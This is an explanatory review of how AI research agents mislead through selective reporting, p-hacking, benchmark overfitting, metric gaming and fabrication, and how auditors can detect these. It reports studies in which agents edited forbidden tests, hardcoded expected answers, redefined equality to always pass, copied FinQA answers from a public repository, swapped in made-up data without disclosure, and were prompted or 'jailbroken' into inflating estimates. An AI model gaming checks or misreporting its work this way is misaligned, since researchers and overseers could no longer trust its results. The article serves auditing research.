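# Detecting metric gaming and selective reporting by automated research agents

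## Research agents and the ways a reported result can mislead

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs analyses or experiments with software tools and reports the results, with or without a person steering it. Such systems came into wide use in 2025, first among programmers and then in economics, political science and other fields that work mostly with data and code. A researcher who tries many analyses and reports the best one will often report a fluke, and agents make this old problem worse because they can try hundreds of analyses in an afternoon and report only one. Auditing such work means finding out how the reported result was chosen and whether the number given for it measures what it is supposed to measure.

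### One run, from question to write-up

A research agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text one word fragment at a time. On its own, the model only writes text. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains that a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model into an agent. The harness carries out the commands that the model writes, adds the output to the text that the model reads next, and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. If the commands can read and write files and run programs, the system is a coding agent; Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The execution log is the record of all the messages, commands and results.

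Gunsilius and fellow economists describe one run in detail. They gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries, merged with figures on immigration to each country. The prompt was written as if from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who was preparing a brief on immigration and public support for welfare and wanted the agent to "lead with the most compelling finding". It suggested a type of regression but did not specify which survey answer to explain.

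The agent first narrowed the field to six questions about welfare. It ran a regression for one question, then ran the same regression for the other five, noting in the log that this was a "breadth check" and not a result-driven change of model. All six estimates were negative, meaning that a higher share of immigrants was associated with less support. The agent then picked the question about government help for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Its main result was that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of immigrants was associated with a 4.6-point decrease in support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

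That last figure is a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as this one if there were no relation and the model's assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. A significant result where no effect exists is a false positive, and the convention is meant to limit false positives to 5% of the tests where there is no effect. That limit applies when the analysis is fixed before anyone looks at the data. In this run, the choice of analysis depended partly on the data. Each regression was defensible, and so was the order of work, but with a slightly different sample the question about housing might have had the clearest estimate, and the p-value in the brief would then have been the one for housing.

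There is nothing odd about this run. When the same economists ran agents thousands of times on a dataset about minimum wages, practically all of them started by inspecting the data, and 97.9% ran some analysis before they wrote any script to a file. About 23.5% went back and edited the script with the final analysis after they had started on the write-up. (The prompt partly encouraged the agents to look around first, as the economists concede.)

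### Exploration, selection, overfitting, gaming and fabrication

People often use "p-hacking", "overfitting" and "cheating" loosely and interchangeably to describe what agents do. It is useful to distinguish five practices, because they leave different traces and because only fabrication, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires intent.

Exploratory analysis is a normal part of science and is not misleading when reported openly. For example, an agent might fit thirty models of hospital readmissions, report that it fitted thirty, show how the results vary, and propose testing the most striking result on next year's patients. Disclosing the number of models does not correct that result's p-value, though. Readers know they should discount it, but not by how much.

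Undisclosed selection, or selective reporting, means choosing which analyses to report based on their results, without saying so. The think-tank run would qualify if the brief printed the estimate for the unemployed and left out the other five. The best-known form is p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant and reporting it as if it had been the only one. *False-Positive Psychology*, a 2011 paper by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, made the danger widely known among psychologists. According to its subtitle, undisclosed flexibility "allows presenting anything as significant".

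Selective reporting is sometimes dishonest, but it can also happen without intent. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2014 that an analyst can make the same error without searching for a significant result, a problem they called the garden of forking paths. The analyst looks at the data, makes a series of choices that seem natural given the data, and perhaps runs only one test. Different data would have made other choices seem natural, and the p-value does not account for those alternatives. Gunsilius and colleagues likewise argue that an agent invalidates the p-value by inspecting the data and revising the analysis, whether or not it was searching for a favourable result. An agent's assurance that it did not look for significance is therefore weak evidence that its p-value is valid.

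Benchmark overfitting occurs when a method is chosen for its score on the test data, which inflates that score. Developers usually split their data in three. They fit the model on the training set, compare versions and tune settings on the validation set, and keep the test set separate to measure how well the method works on new cases. Suppose that an agent builds 200 versions of an image classifier and keeps whichever scores highest on the test set. The agent has then used the test set for validation, and part of the winner's score is luck with those particular images. That part disappears on new images of the same kind. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it can happen gradually if the agent bases each new version on the last test score.

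In metric gaming, the score improves but the thing it is meant to measure does not. An agent that has to make a program faster might store the answers from an earlier run and print them without computing anything, which would greatly reduce the measured run time. That looks deliberate and may be, but an agent can also game a metric without realising it. A pneumonia classifier could score well by recognising a label that one hospital's X-ray machine prints in the corner of the image, with nothing in the log to suggest that the agent had noticed. This differs from overfitting in a way that matters to an auditor. New data of the same kind will expose an overfitted classifier, but the X-ray classifier will keep scoring well on new images from the same hospitals, so someone has to examine how it arrives at its score.

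Fabrication is reporting a result that no run produced. For example, a training job crashes overnight, and the report the next morning gives its accuracy as 91%. The word implies that a person who fabricates a result knew it didn't exist. It fits a language model less well, because a model can fill in a plausible figure as it continues text, without any trace of a decision to deceive. An auditor can still establish that no run produced the number, which is serious whatever the model intended.

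Plain error is easy to mistake for fabrication. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared agents with chatbots and separated loud failures, where the script does not run or does not return every result, from silent ones, where the script runs but returns a wrong value. The agent removed almost all of the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones, so most of the remaining failures were silent. Unlike a fabricated number, a wrong number from a silent failure comes from a script that an auditor can rerun.

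### What search does to a p-value

An agent that runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level, each of an effect that does not exist, and reports only the smallest p-value has a 64% chance of reporting a significant result. Each test has a 0.95 probability of being non-significant, so the probability that all twenty are non-significant is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With a hundred tests, the chance of at least one significant result rises to 99.4%.

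The search need not be that thorough to do damage. In an example that Gunsilius and colleagues work through, an agent has only two analyses to choose from, and it reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the p-value of that first analysis. It leans towards good-looking results, in other words, without insisting on them. When there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so over many datasets the agent reports the first analysis half of the time. Among the datasets where it does, the share with a p-value of u or less works out as

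(u − u²/2) ÷ ½ = 2u − u².

At u = 0.05 this is 9.75%. A mild preference between two analyses has nearly doubled the rate of false positives.

In one of their simulations, the same economists used a greedier rule, which reports the smallest of six independent p-values 80% of the time and one of the six at random otherwise. The share of reported p-values at or below u is then 0.2u + 0.8[1 − (1 − u)⁶], which is 22% at the 5% threshold.

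Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. Four recent models returned a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. GPT-6-Luna had the highest rate, with 97 of 99 datasets. The trials had nine outcomes, each measured twice. Testing each of these eighteen measures once would give at least one significant result in about 60% of datasets if the tests were independent, and in fewer if they were correlated, so the number of outcomes alone cannot explain the 98% rate. The agent could also choose the subgroup and the form of the regression, and each choice multiplied the number of tests it could run.

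### What search does to a test score

Scores on a test set also vary by chance. A model that is right on 80% of all cases will rarely score exactly 80% on a test of 1,000 cases. Its score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points.

If an agent tests 100 models on 1,000 cases, and every model is truly 80% accurate with independent errors, the best one will score around 83.2%. This is because the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that reports this score will seem to have found a respectable improvement of about 3 points, but the improvement will vanish on new cases. Testing more models increases the error slowly, and the best of 1,000 would look about 4 points too good. A larger test set reliably reduces the error. With 10,000 test cases, the best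 of 100 models would look only about 1 point too good.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead may be real. The arithmetic shows the size of the lead that chance alone can produce, which is the figure to compare with a claimed gain of two or three points.

Both calculations assume independent attempts, but an agent's attempts are rarely independent. The agent drops one control variable or changes one setting, then tries again on the same data. The resulting correlation between tests lowers both figures. If all twenty tests were identical, either all or none would be significant, and the chance of a false finding would return to 5%. For twenty normally distributed test statistics, the chance of at least one significant result is about 42% when every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 15% when the correlation is 0.9. The average is still one false positive per twenty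 tests, but false positives cluster in the same datasets, so more datasets have none.

When models fail on the same test cases, an easy draw of cases raises all their scores together, so the winner's lead depends only on the luck they do not share. If the scores have correlation ρ with one another, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), falling from 3.2 points to about 2.2 when ρ is 0.5 and to 1 point when ρ is 0.9.

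The number of attempts alone is therefore a poor guide to how much to discount a result. The count also varies widely between runs. When Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment in their minimum-wage data and ran another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on the data 200 times, the agent's count of its own tests ranged from 12 to 1,252. Many of those tests must have been near-copies of one another, so readers can't tell from the total how many independent chances of a false positive there were.

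### How common research agents are

Nobody has a good count of how many published results come from such runs. The best figures are from surveys of researchers, and several of the larger surveys come from companies that sell the tools.

Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, and 6% or less in public health, education and communication. Doctoral students and postdocs were more than twice as likely as tenured professors to use agents that often. Among agent users, 97% had AI write code for data analysis, the part of research where analytic flexibility lies.

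The 20% could be too high or too low. The researchers recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude accounts, so the sample probably overrepresents curious people, and Anthropic also makes Claude Code, the agent that 86% of the users named. But the question covered only command-line agents, so it missed anyone who used an agent solely through a desktop application. The survey is also more than half a year old, which is a long time in this field.

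The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, a US professional body, sponsored a second survey, which 322 of its members answered in April and May 2026. According to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), 84% had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and 29% had used AI coding tools, a looser category than coding agents. Nearly four in ten worked at institutions with no formal AI policy, and 91% wanted clearer standards for when and how to disclose AI tools in research.

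Figures on AI use across science mostly cover AI in general, with less on agents. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed over 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that make discoveries with limited human guidance as at an early stage but gaining ground. So agents today typically do the analysis within projects that people run.

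Usage records suggest that people bring the research question and hand over the data analysis, where many of the choices that can change a result are made. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a Chinese news report on the study, IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), data analysis made up 48.1% of the research sessions in Claude Code from August and September 2026, and forming ideas and hypotheses only 2.1%.

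It is harder to say how closely users then check the results. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Some will have checked the rest by other means. But a user who reads only the final answer can't tell whether it came from the first analysis or the fortieth.

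### What an auditor may hold

An auditor often has only the finished report, which can reveal errors and implausible numbers but gives only weak evidence of whether the result was selected from many. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents each fit 100 specifications and report one. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices (outcome, sample, controls, model and test). An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. An AI reviewer, shown roughly what a reader of a published paper would see, checked the 160 reported specifications for major methodological errors and passed 86% of them. Agents assigned opposite beliefs had reached opposite conclusions from the same data, mostly by acceptable methods.

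The execution log shows attempts that the report leaves out, but it may have gaps. OpenAI's models, for instance, return only summaries of their internal reasoning, so the log may omit the point where the agent made a choice. Even a complete log misses part of the garden of forking paths, because it records only what the agent ran on the data it had, not what it would have run on other data.

An auditor needs access to the agent itself to test whether its choice of analysis depended on the data. A language model's parameters do not change during use, and it carries no memory from one run to the next unless the harness stores notes for it. An auditor with the same model, harness, prompt and files can therefore reset the agent, give it altered data, and check whether it still picks the same analysis. An auditor cannot reset a human analyst in this way, because the analyst would remember the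 original data.

A dated plan, written before anyone saw the results, lets the auditor compare the reported analysis with the one the researchers intended. The more specific the plan, the more this helps. A plan to "estimate the effect of the programme on wellbeing" would leave most choices about the analysis open.

Running an analysis on new data tests it regardless of how it was chosen, because chance patterns in the old data cannot have affected the new data. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that agents had written while searching simulated trials and ran them unchanged on fresh datasets in which the treatment had no effect. The programs gave a significant result in 4.1% to 5.9% of these datasets, about what a valid test at the 5% level should give. The code was valid, and only the choice of which analysis to report had depended on the old data.

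## Experiments on agents that do machine-learning research

An agent can carry out a whole machine-learning project alone, because both the experiment and the measurement are computer programs. This also makes machine learning a convenient field for testing how agents behave. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports the most detailed tests, on two open-source systems that take a research task and return a finished paper.

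Agent Laboratory works through fixed stages, from literature review and planning to experiments and write-up. The AI Scientist v2 writes a proposed experiment to a file, then explores many versions of the experiment as a branching tree. In both systems, a language model compares the candidate runs and picks one to develop further or report. The researchers kept each system's default models, except that they used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code in The AI Scientist v2 because the default model had been withdrawn.

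### An invented task

A language model is trained on much of the public web, probably including many well-known datasets and their solutions. An agent that does well on such a dataset may have memorized the answers, and an agent that chooses one dataset over another may do so because it is famous rather than because it is easy. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task that, as far as they know, appears nowhere online.

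Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. The agent has to build a program that sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule. A row counts as "accept" only if it meets all of the rule's conditions, for example that it has exactly three triangles, that its fourth symbol is red, and that it has an even number of squares. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could make the task harder or easier, mislabel some rows on purpose, and work out what score an honest method could reach.

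### Which benchmarks the agents chose

To test how agents choose benchmarks, the researchers built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, and shuffled the list before every run. They listed each dataset with an invented "state of the art" score, supposedly the best result from earlier methods, and gave easier datasets higher scores. The agent had to choose four datasets on which to evaluate its method. It could use the listed scores to pick easy datasets and make its method look better.

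Agent Laboratory selected datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of these it took the first four of the twenty on the list. A random choice would do that about once in 4,845 tries. When the researchers removed the earlier scores from the prompt, the rate was still 79.6%. This did not favour easy datasets here, because the list was in random order, but a user who happened to list the easy datasets first would get a flattering evaluation without anyone intending it.

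The AI Scientist v2 responded to earlier scores. When its prompt included them, 47.1% of its choices fell in the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% without them. An even spread would give 20%.

Some of this may be cherry-picking, but the prompt partly invited it by asking the agent to justify its choice by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths". A high earlier score is also hard to beat, so these datasets were an odd choice for an agent that wanted to claim an improvement. Only 350 of the 1,000 proposals written with the scores, and 308 of the 1,000 written without them, named any datasets, so the percentages describe about a third of what the system produced. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is weaker evidence that the agent sought flattering results than the percentages alone suggest.

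### Whether the agents used the test data

To find out whether the agents trained on test data, Luo and colleagues planted wrong labels, adapting an idea that the economists Federico Echenique and Kevin He proposed for catching p-hackers. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test sets or in the training set as well, without telling the agents. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, an agent that works out the hidden rule perfectly will still match only 80% of the labels. A score well above 80% means that the agent either saw the test labels or did not use the test set it was given.

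Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling in one of 20 runs, scoring 71.0%. The code from that run evaluated the method on only part of the data. The excess could easily be luck, since on a subset of 1,000 cases, for example, a perfect method's score would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. In another run, the agent generated its own dataset, according to the log for faster training or prototyping. Neither run's paper mentioned the change of data.

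The AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. The prompt included code for loading the real datasets, but in these runs the system used a subsample or made up new data, and the papers did not always mention this. A reader who saw only the paper and did not know about the planted errors would have had no reason to doubt a perfect score on such a simple-looking task.

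The researchers found no run in which either system had peeked at the test data, but the ceiling can miss a small leak. Eight of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 57%, little better than guessing, and would have stayed well under the ceiling even if a leak had added a few points.

### Which metric the agents reported

It is hard to tell whether an agent has picked a metric for its result if one metric is better suited to the task anyway. Luo and colleagues therefore invented two that were equally suitable. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row a weight C, the number of different shapes in it:

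shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of C over correctly classified rows) ÷ (sum of C over all rows).

A correct answer on a row with four different shapes counts four times as much as one on a row with a single shape. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours.

The researchers then made the two metrics differ by flipping 30% of the test labels among rows with four different shapes, or among rows with four different colours. With the first kind of error, a simple classifier scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour. With the second, it scored 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour. An agent could make its result look better by reporting only the higher score.

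Agent Laboratory's choice of which metrics to report depended on which one the prompt listed first. When the shape metric came first, the agent reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. According to the logs, it made this choice while planning, before it had any results. When the colour metric came first, the agent reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. It left out colour in three of the ten runs where colour was the lower metric and in none of the ten where it was the higher. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would chance about one time in ten.

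The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and only the shape metric in two. In the other 16 it reported neither, and instead used something else, such as its training loss (the error on its training data). The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system, but with ten runs for each combination of prompt and error, they could have detected only a strong preference for the flattering metric. They did find that neither system reliably reported the metrics it had been given.

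### Which run the selection step picked

The test of the selection step gave the clearest result. Luo and colleagues took five candidate runs from the logs of each research project, all ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the best run on training and validation data had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would choose the same run in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version, ten for each of 20 projects.

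| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

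The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate when the scores were genuine, but chose it 49% of the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory showed a smaller shift in the same direction. The ten repeats within a project are not independent, so the paper's significance tests overstate the precision of these figures. The shift in The AI Scientist v2 is too large for that to matter much.

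The reversed candidates were also strange, because a run that does worst on its training data and best on the test data probably contains a bug. A careful researcher would look for it before reporting anything.

The fault lies mainly in the design of the two systems, which gives the selection step access to the test scores. This inflates the reported score, but the experiment did not measure by how much. If five candidates were equally good, each about 80% accurate, and the test set had 10,000 cases, as in this experiment, picking the highest test score would add only about half a percentage point.

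### What the press called fabrication

Shah presented the work at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. Some of the coverage was harsher than the paper. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the agents had fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese version of a *Science* news story, referred to forged data and p-hacking.

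The paper does use the word "fabricated", but for datasets that The AI Scientist v2 made up when its plan did not specify a benchmark. When a system tested its method on made-up data, a program still produced the score, but the system's paper misled readers by letting them think the score came from the benchmark. This is serious because the score does not measure how the method performs on the benchmark. It is still different from reporting a number that no run produced, and an auditor can discover it by checking which data the program loads.

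"P-hacking" is a more accurate term, since both systems' selection steps favoured runs with good test scores. But Luo and colleagues showed this using altered scores, and did not count how many finished papers had left out worse runs.

Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the paper, says in a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems do peek at test data. The paper reports that neither system did. It attributes the suspicious scores to the systems' use of subsamples or synthetic data, which fits its own conclusion better than the claim in the talk.

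Developers of the two systems did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", NDTV reported. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said his team did not advocate publishing its output as is.

### Longer searches and unreliable validation scores

An agent that cannot see the test scores can still submit a solution that is not its best. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The agents searched through many candidate solutions and used validation scores to decide which to improve and which to submit. Submitting the candidate with the best test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won a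 medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

That gap measures how much is lost by choosing by validation score, but it overstates what better validation could recover, because part of the gap is luck on the test set, which no validation score could predict.

In *AIRA2*, a Meta study involving several of the same researchers, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked where the gap comes from. They first let agents split the data themselves and report their own validation scores, as in the earlier work. Two extra days of search did not improve the agents' average position on the human leaderboard, which was the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72.

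The researchers then stopped letting the agents score their own candidates. They set aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% for the final choice, hid both sets of labels from the agents, and scored every candidate in a separate environment. With this change, the agents reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found evidence against the obvious explanation for the earlier stagnation, that the agents had gradually fitted their solutions to the validation data. Their new set-up still used one fixed set of data to guide the whole search. If the agents were fitting their solutions to that set, choosing the final candidate by its score there should have worked much worse than choosing it by its score on the untouched data. The two methods did about equally well, and test performance kept improving under both.

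The researchers concluded that noise in the scoring had caused the problem. When every candidate has its own split of the data, some get an easy split, and the search builds on those candidates. In some cases, a bug in an agent's evaluation code produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data, and no correctly scored candidate could then overtake it. The new procedure changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. The researchers also warn that true overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

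*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why ordinary machine-learning research overfits so little, although an agent that keeps adjusting its model to one validation set could in principle overfit badly. Its answer is that a solution that fits into a short text has little room to store the quirks of particular data. Both studies suggest that a long search does less damage than the number of attempts alone would imply, as long as every candidate is evaluated with the same reliable test.

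### Answers downloaded from the internet

The Meta researchers also ran their agent on AIRS-Bench, a collection of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. The agent beat the best recorded result on 11 of them. When the researchers read the code behind those 11 results, they found problems in five.

The worst case was on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the dataset's public repository, took the correct answers from it, and built a table matching each test question to its answer. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with an earlier best of 0.78. On a task about what pronouns refer to, in all three runs that beat the record, the agent trained a model on public data that turned out to be the benchmark's test set. On a programming benchmark, the agent used an existing model whose training data probably included the problems.

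The remaining two cases, both tasks on comparing sentences, were milder. The agent started from models that others had already trained on a very similar problem. Anyone may use such a model, but the score then reflects the choice of model more than any new method. The six results without problems included all four tasks on predicting the properties of molecules, where the agent had trained its models from scratch.

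The FinQA case helps explain why Luo and colleagues saw no peeking. Their task was new, so there were no answers online to download. They found that two systems did not train on a test set stored next to the training data, but they did not test whether the same systems would look up the answers to a public benchmark. Hiding the labels, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did, could not prevent what happened in the FinQA case, because the agent got the answers from somewhere else.

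### Tasks that an honest agent cannot pass

On most benchmarks, someone has to read the code to tell a gamed score from an honest one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took programming tasks with unit tests, which check whether code gives the right output, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, the changed test might require 5. In a second version, one test required 4 and another required 5. The prompt told the agent to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed must have broken the instructions.

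These were software tasks for coding agents, but a research agent has a similar incentive to cheat when it must beat a target score that no honest method can reach.

GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects when one test had been altered, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained programming problems with one altered test. Some agents edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Another method was to redefine equality so that every comparison returned true.

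The wording of the prompt affected cheating much more on the short problems than on the larger software tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory short problems when the prompt told it to implement the function and pass all the tests, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. On the larger tasks, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

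Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%. This option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all models, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways.

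These rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Some agents may also have passed without meaning to cheat. A programmer who finds that one test conflicts with the instructions might reasonably assume the instructions are out of date. Consistent with this, GPT-5 passed a larger share of the tasks with a single altered test than of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other. However, the prompt had told the agents what to do when the tests and instructions conflicted.

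### How far the 2025 results carry over

Nobody appears to have repeated Luo and colleagues' four tests with models from 2026. Some of their findings were probably due to the models of the time. Taking the first four items on a list and replacing the requested metric with training loss both look like failures to follow a long prompt, and newer models may well make these mistakes less often.

The selection result is likely to hold for longer, because a better model inside the same system would still have access to the test scores. It might ignore them, but nobody has shown that it would. But the fault is easy to fix by keeping the scores out of the selection step, so an auditor should check whether a particular system's selection step receives them before assuming that the 49% applies.

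The evidence on whether newer models game metrics less is mixed. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent that copied the FinQA answers ran on one of Google's Gemini 3 models, so gaming still occurred in early 2026.

Later studies of whole papers have not established whether agents select their results more or less than they did in 2025. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study of 135 papers written by nine agents. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114 of the papers, and only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. These figures cover defects of any kind, so they do not show how often agents reported results selectively.

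*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a more encouraging case, a twelve-week project in which 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, published studies and criticised one another's work. In the project's first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected claims of their own before publication. These agents worked where others could see and check their results, while the systems tested in 2025 worked alone. The agents in Maier's project also used newer models, and there was no comparison group to separate the effect of the models from that of the setting.

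## Experiments on agents that analyse data

Most questions in economics or medicine have no answer key, unlike the shapes-and-colours task. Competent analysts often reach different answers from the same data, so an unusual result from an agent is not in itself a sign of selective reporting. An experiment has to show something more, for example that the agent's answer shifts with something that should not matter, such as the politics of the person asking, or that the agent reports an effect in data that contain none.

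### How far human analysts disagree

In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found significant evidence that they were. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Allen and Peterson (2026) note in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread. The differences came from choices such as which control variables to include and what kind of model to fit. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found similar variability in 2020 among teams that analysed the same brain-imaging dataset.

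In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for government welfare programmes. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. In 2026 Breznau and the economist George Borjas compared the results with the teams' views on immigration. Teams that opposed immigration tended to conclude that it weakens support for welfare, and teams that favoured it tended to conclude the opposite.

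This suggests that beliefs influence analysis but doesn't prove it, because nobody assigned the teams their beliefs. Economists and sociologists, for instance, might differ both in their politics and in the models they have learned to use. Human teams also rarely record the analyses they discard, so their reports don't show how many models they tried. With agents, a researcher can assign the beliefs and log every analysis, including the discarded ones.

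### Pushing agents to confirm a hypothesis

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a study of this kind with agents in place of teams. The agents analysed three datasets, the first of which was the football records. The second came from a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the agents had to say whether AI tools slow programmers down. The third was a long series of US election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

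For each dataset, the researchers fixed the quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card, so that agents would not disagree merely because they measured different things. The agents decided everything else, including how to clean the data and which controls to use, and then stated whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

The researchers used two Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025, and five versions of the prompt. One version was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one as plausible. In the fourth, they asked the agent to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis, within conventional practice. In the fifth, they openly encouraged p-hacking-style exploration.

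Across 4,946 runs, agents with the same data and the same target often reached different conclusions. On the election surveys, even the analyses that passed an audit differed on the direction of the effect. Changing the prompt shifted the whole range of results. When the prompt encouraged p-hacking, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher on the election surveys and 66 points higher on the programming trial than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a comparatively modest effect.

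An auditing agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the log of every run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It rejected 23% of runs with the neutral prompt and 57% with the prompt that encouraged p-hacking. For Qwen3 Coder, the rates were 29% and 84%. In pilot runs, some agents had recalled the published football finding from their training and never analysed the data.

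If the auditor was right, agents under pressure to confirm a hypothesis also did worse work. But the auditor was one of the four models under test and may have been lenient towards its own runs. Comparisons among only the approved runs are also weaker, because the auditor rejected 84% of one group and 29% of another, so the remaining runs differ in more than the prompt they received. Bertran and colleagues found the same upward trend across all runs, where this selection problem does not arise.

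In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (2026), Samuel Asher and colleagues report 640 runs on four published studies that had found no effect. According to Miao and colleagues, explicit prompting could "jailbreak" the agents, getting them past the restraint their developers had trained into them, and they then inflated their estimates. Ordinary prompts and prompts that favoured a direction shifted the estimates only modestly. In both studies, telling an agent what to expect had much less effect than telling it to search for a result.

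### Giving agents a political view

Miao and colleagues challenged the reassuring part of that conclusion. They used the immigration and welfare data that the human teams had analysed, and gave each agent a persona. Some personas were scientists with strong views that immigration laws "should be made significantly tougher", and others were scientists who wanted the laws relaxed. Every agent received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The prompts did not request a particular result or mention p-hacking.

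Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and fitted its hundred models in ten rounds of ten. Between rounds it explained what it would change next, and at the end it chose its main finding. The researchers ran 20 agents with each persona.

The agents reported how much support for welfare changed when the share of immigrants in a country rose by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 2.0 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents' estimates. The corresponding gap among 42 human teams was 2.8 points, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

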